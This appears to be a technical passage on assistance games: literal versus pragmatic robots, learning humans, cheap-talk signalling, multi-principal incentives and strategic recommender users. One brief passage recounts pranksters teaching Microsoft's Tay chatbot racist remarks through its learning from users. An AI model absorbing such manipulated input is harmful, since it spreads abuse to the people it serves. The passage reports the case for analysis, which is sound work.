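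The robot that expects a noisy expert does best with that human, but it succeeds only 75% of the time with a pedagogic one, presumably because it attributes some of her deliberate signals to chance. The pattern was much the same in a follow-up with ten kinds of human, half of whom tended to wait.

### Which mistake is worse

A designer often can't tell whether people will teach a robot or just do the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which wrong assumption does more damage. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass by watching a person. If the grass is allowed, an expert who is just doing the task is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

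Suppose the grass is at first equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the human takes the pavement. A literal robot still gives the grass a 1/3 chance of being allowed, while a pragmatic one concludes that it is forbidden. The literal robot has learned less than it could have if the human was teaching, and the pragmatic robot has become certain without good reason if she wasn't.

Assume that each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects, and that the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the expert does. Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairs then have a fixed order. With J for the shared payoff and the human named first,

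$$J(\text{pedagogic},\text{pragmatic})\ge J(\text{pedagogic},\text{literal})\ge J(\text{expert},\text{literal})\ge J(\text{expert},\text{pragmatic}).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is a best response to the human it expects. The middle one is the assumption about the pedagogic human. So a literal robot with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pragmatic robot with an expert, whatever the game. (In the third row of the table above, the robots that expect a rational teacher and a rational expert score 74% and 70%. By this argument the order can't really be reversed, so the gap must come from sampling or from errors in the planning.)

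This comparison ranks two mistakes, but a designer has to choose between two robots. In the cooking example, the robot starts out 75% sure that the cook wants soup. Bread goes into both soup and sandwiches, while tomatoes go only into soup. The literal robot makes soup whichever she adds. The pragmatic robot makes a sandwich if she adds bread, so when an expert wants soup, it makes the wrong dish half the time.

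| | Pedagogic human | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 62.5% |

The ranking guarantees that the literal robot has the better worst case in every game with a shared payoff. But if the human is pedagogic with probability q, the pragmatic robot succeeds with probability 0.625 + 0.375q, which exceeds the literal robot's 0.75 when q is above 1/3. In the game with two shapes made of blocks, with a prior of 0.2 on the low shape, the literal robot earns 1.6 with either human, while the pragmatic robot earns 2.0 if the human is pedagogic and 1.2 otherwise, so it does better on average only when q is above 1/2. The theorem alone therefore doesn't favour either design, because the better choice depends on how people behave.

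### What the demonstrations showed

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on demonstrations from about 60 people, recorded in the earlier experiment with coloured tiles. A robot succeeded if it guessed the right reward function out of eight. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

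The literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were teaching. The difference wasn't significant but is still surprising, because the pragmatic robot's model of a teacher came from cognitive science and had parameters chosen to match these same demonstrations. When simulated teachers followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, as expected.

One explanation is that some people in the teaching group taught only some of the time or not at all. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people who were meant to be teaching, while the expert model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would have been more accurate than the literal one, so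 people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

A more accurate model of the human might seem the obvious remedy. A model that mixed expert and pedagogic actions predicted the teachers' behaviour much better than either model alone, but giving it to the pragmatic robot didn't improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse for inferring goals, and they prove it with nine demonstrations:

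| Goal | Action x | Action y | Action z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only y leaves the goal in doubt. Two models give the same probabilities under goal A, but under goal B one gives y a probability of 1/3, which matches the data, and the other gives it 2/3. The accurate model makes the nine demonstrations four times as probable. But if the robot starts with the goals equally likely, then after seeing y it assigns B a probability of 1/2 with the accurate model and 2/3 with the other, and B was in fact the goal in 2/3 of the demonstrations that showed y. The probability that the robot assigns to all nine true goals together is 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the other.

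The example depends on the robot having the wrong prior. Six of the nine demonstrations came from B, and with a prior of 2/3 on B the accurate model would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128. So the example isn't a reason to prefer bad models in general. But a robot that works with people will usually have a prior and a model that are both somewhat wrong, and improving only one of them can make its guesses worse.

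### The case for leaving her more control

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. In the kitchen, a human who wants a sandwich can never get one from the literal robot, but she can get either dish from the pragmatic robot if she picks the right ingredient. The same is true of their block game when the literal robot starts out too confident in the wrong shape.

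The two sides measure different things. Lazarski and Fisac study what the human could achieve by choosing well. They show, using a proof and a computed example but no human participants, that a literal robot can leave her with no way to get what she wants. Milli and Dragan study what robots would have inferred from people's actual choices. Their data show that a robot with a good model of teaching can still misread real teachers. But the people in that experiment thought they were demonstrating to another person, and they never saw a robot misunderstand them, so they had no chance to adjust.

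Whether the human adjusts to the robot could easily decide which design is better. Suppose the cook prepares ten meals with a robot that starts each one 75% sure of soup. The literal robot gets 7.5 of them right on average. With the pragmatic robot, she succeeds 62.5% of the time until she notices how it interprets bread, and then she succeeds every time. She does better with the pragmatic robot if she needs no more than six meals to notice. For a robot that someone will use only once, the literal design is better if few people teach.

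### Whether people adapt to the learner

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would just watch. The pragmatic "student" did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, but there was no difference with two, three or four, and its advantage over all the games was marginal (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one always tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If so, the pilot mostly tested both robots with people who were teaching. Its results favour the pragmatic robot, whereas the tile data slightly favoured the literal one, but the pilot is too small to settle the question.

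There is better evidence that people change their behaviour to suit a learning system. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a music player. They promised half of them personalised recommendations at the end, and gave each person one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. People who heard that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who heard that it mainly used listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure.

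So whether someone teaches depends partly on what she believes about the learner, and the designer can tell her about the learner rather than just guess whether she will teach. The experiment doesn't show that people teach well or that they follow any particular model of teaching.

### A human who is still finding out what she wants

Both robots assume that the human knows her goal. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, she has to discover it. In each round, she suggests one of several options, and the robot picks an option, which may not be the one she suggested. She then sees the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

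Suppose the human knows that one option succeeds half the time, but doesn't know that a new one would succeed 80% of the time. She tries the new one once, it fails, and she goes back to the old one. A robot that treats her suggestions as settled preferences may then give her the old option for good, and she would lose an average of 0.3 successes per round without ever finding out. A robot that knows she is learning would have her try the new option a few more times and then watch what she suggests, because she has to get the information herself before she can pass it on.

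Chan and colleagues simulated this with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much reward the robot added, compared with leaving her alone:

| How the simulated human learns | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she knows what she wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| usually picks whatever has done best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
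| picks an option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The assumption that the human already knew her preferences made the robot worse than useless in four cases out of five. The near-perfect planner had little to gain from help, and her small loss comes from the robot's imperfect training.

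The human who switches after every failure is a poor learner on her own, because she keeps abandoning good options. Yet the robot helps her most, because it can tell from her next suggestion whether the last option succeeded. With help she does almost as well as the near-perfect planner does alone. This advantage shrinks if her own choices take effect, because her switches then use up rounds. A robot with the wrong model of how someone learns often did harm, and because all the humans were simulated, a designer can't tell from these results which model to use for real people.

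### A human who wants something slightly different

Now suppose a tenant knows how cold her flat feels, and a heating robot has to choose a setting. The best setting for the robot, taking into account the landlord's fuel bill, is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The tenant prefers θ + 0.1. If the robot chooses a, its loss is (a − θ)² and hers is (a − θ − 0.1)². She can send the robot any message, and the message affects her loss only through the robot's choice.

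She can't simply report θ. If the robot believed her, she would add 0.1 to every report, the robot would learn to subtract it, and she would add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium of such a game the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value.

With two messages, "low" for θ below t and "high" for θ above it, the robot chooses the middle of the interval, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A tenant exactly at t must be indifferent between the two, so her favourite setting has to be halfway between them:

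$$t+0.1=\frac12\left(\frac t2+\frac{1+t}{2}\right)\;\Rightarrow\;t=0.3.$$

The robot therefore chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An even split would be more informative, but some tenants would not keep to it. The robot would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a tenant at 0.45, who would like 0.55, would say "high" because 0.75 is closer. To prevent this, "high" has to cover so much of the range that it is a poor choice for anyone near the boundary.

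The same condition makes each interval 0.4 longer than the one below it. Three intervals would have a total length of at least 1.2, which doesn't fit, so two messages are the most she can use. An interval of length L contributes L³/12 to the expected squared error, which gives

$$\frac{0.3^3+0.7^3}{12}\approx 0.031,$$

compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, if the robot learns nothing, and 0 if it learns θ exactly.

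This hurts the tenant as much as the robot. The robot's setting is right on average after either message, so her expected loss is always the robot's plus 0.1², or 0.01. She loses about 0.041 in this equilibrium and would lose only 0.01 if the robot knew θ. Before she knows how cold the flat will be, she would commit to telling the truth if she could. Once she knows, she would rather exaggerate, and the robot allows for that. Exaggerating therefore gains her nothing on average, and it keeps her from conveying detail that would help them both.

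A smaller difference in aims lets more information through:

| Difference in aims | Most messages | Robot's loss | Tenant's loss | Tenant's loss if the robot knew θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

At 0.25 and above, the robot gains nothing by listening to her. These are also the best equilibria available. As in the game with coloured buttons, there is always an equilibrium in which the robot ignores her. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they have to choose before the sender learns the truth.

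### Several humans and one robot

A robot that serves several people can't share every person's goal, even if it aims only to maximize their total payoff. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that each person then has a reason to misrepresent what she wants.

Suppose two flatmates each show a cleaning robot how many minutes out of ten to spend in the kitchen, and the robot spends the average of the two. One wants 4 and the other wants 6. If both are honest, it spends 5. But the second can get the 6 she wants by showing 8, the first can then show 0 to bring the average down to 4, and they end up showing 0 and 10. The robot still spends 5 minutes there, but it would also spend 5 if the second flatmate wanted 9, even though the honest average would then be 6.5. The robot can no longer learn from their demonstrations how much time each of them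 wants it to spend in the kitchen.

A different rule for combining demonstrations won't solve this in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard, which covers cases where what people show matters only through its effect on the robot and the rule involves no chance. In those cases, if a rule allows more than two outcomes and doesn't let one person decide, at least one person has no strategy that is best whatever the others do.

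However, demonstrations can have consequences of their own. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people have no reason to mislead the robot if they get enough of their reward from their own actions. A partial version of this result appears in an example with three voters and three options, where a voter's values for the options add up to 1. Suppose she values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters have split between her second and third choices. An honest vote makes a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average. A vote for her second choice gives her 0.4, so she misreports. If she also receives whatever she votes for, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and misreporting is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. Over all possible values, the share of cases in which she would misreport falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

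In the paperclip game, the human gives up reward on her own two items to inform the robot, which limits how far she will go to inform it. Here, a similar loss limits how far she will go to mislead it. Fickinger and colleagues contrast this with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its users. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks, and their messages affected them only through what Tay learned.

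### Users who steer a recommender

People may also act strategically towards a system that has the same objective as they do. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed TikTok users and found that nearly 60% chose what to watch in order to influence what the app would show them later. Some watched videos they didn't care for because they wanted more on the same topic, and others avoided topics they liked to keep those topics from filling their feeds.

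*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) describes a user who skips a few comedy videos she would enjoy because watching them would give the platform the wrong idea of her taste. For one user, this is ordinary teaching. The paper finds that both she and the platform end up better off, as Milli and Dragan's ranking would suggest for a pedagogic human and a literal robot.

With many users the result can be worse. In the model of Haupt and colleagues, the platform observes what new users choose and then recommends content, assuming they simply watch what they like. Users with minority tastes respond by watching more of what is typical of their group, even when they don't enjoy it, and they may avoid mainstream videos they would enjoy. They have reason to worry about being misread, since *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows that a system that tolerates small errors can ignore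 minority tastes altogether and still serve the majority perfectly.

A user who exaggerates can also make things harder for others like her. If most keen hikers watch only hiking videos, one who also watches popular comedy no longer looks like a hiker. The ranking of literal and pragmatic robots doesn't rule this out, because it applies to players who share a single payoff, and each of these users pursues her own.

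Data collected under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another, so the platform faces the circular problem that assistance games began with. Haupt and colleagues suggest three changes: recommend minority content more often than the data alone would justify, choose the first videos so that people can enjoy them and still reveal their tastes, and tell users that the platform won't learn from videos that almost everyone likes. With the third change, a hiker could watch the popular comedy without having to consider what the platform would learn from it.
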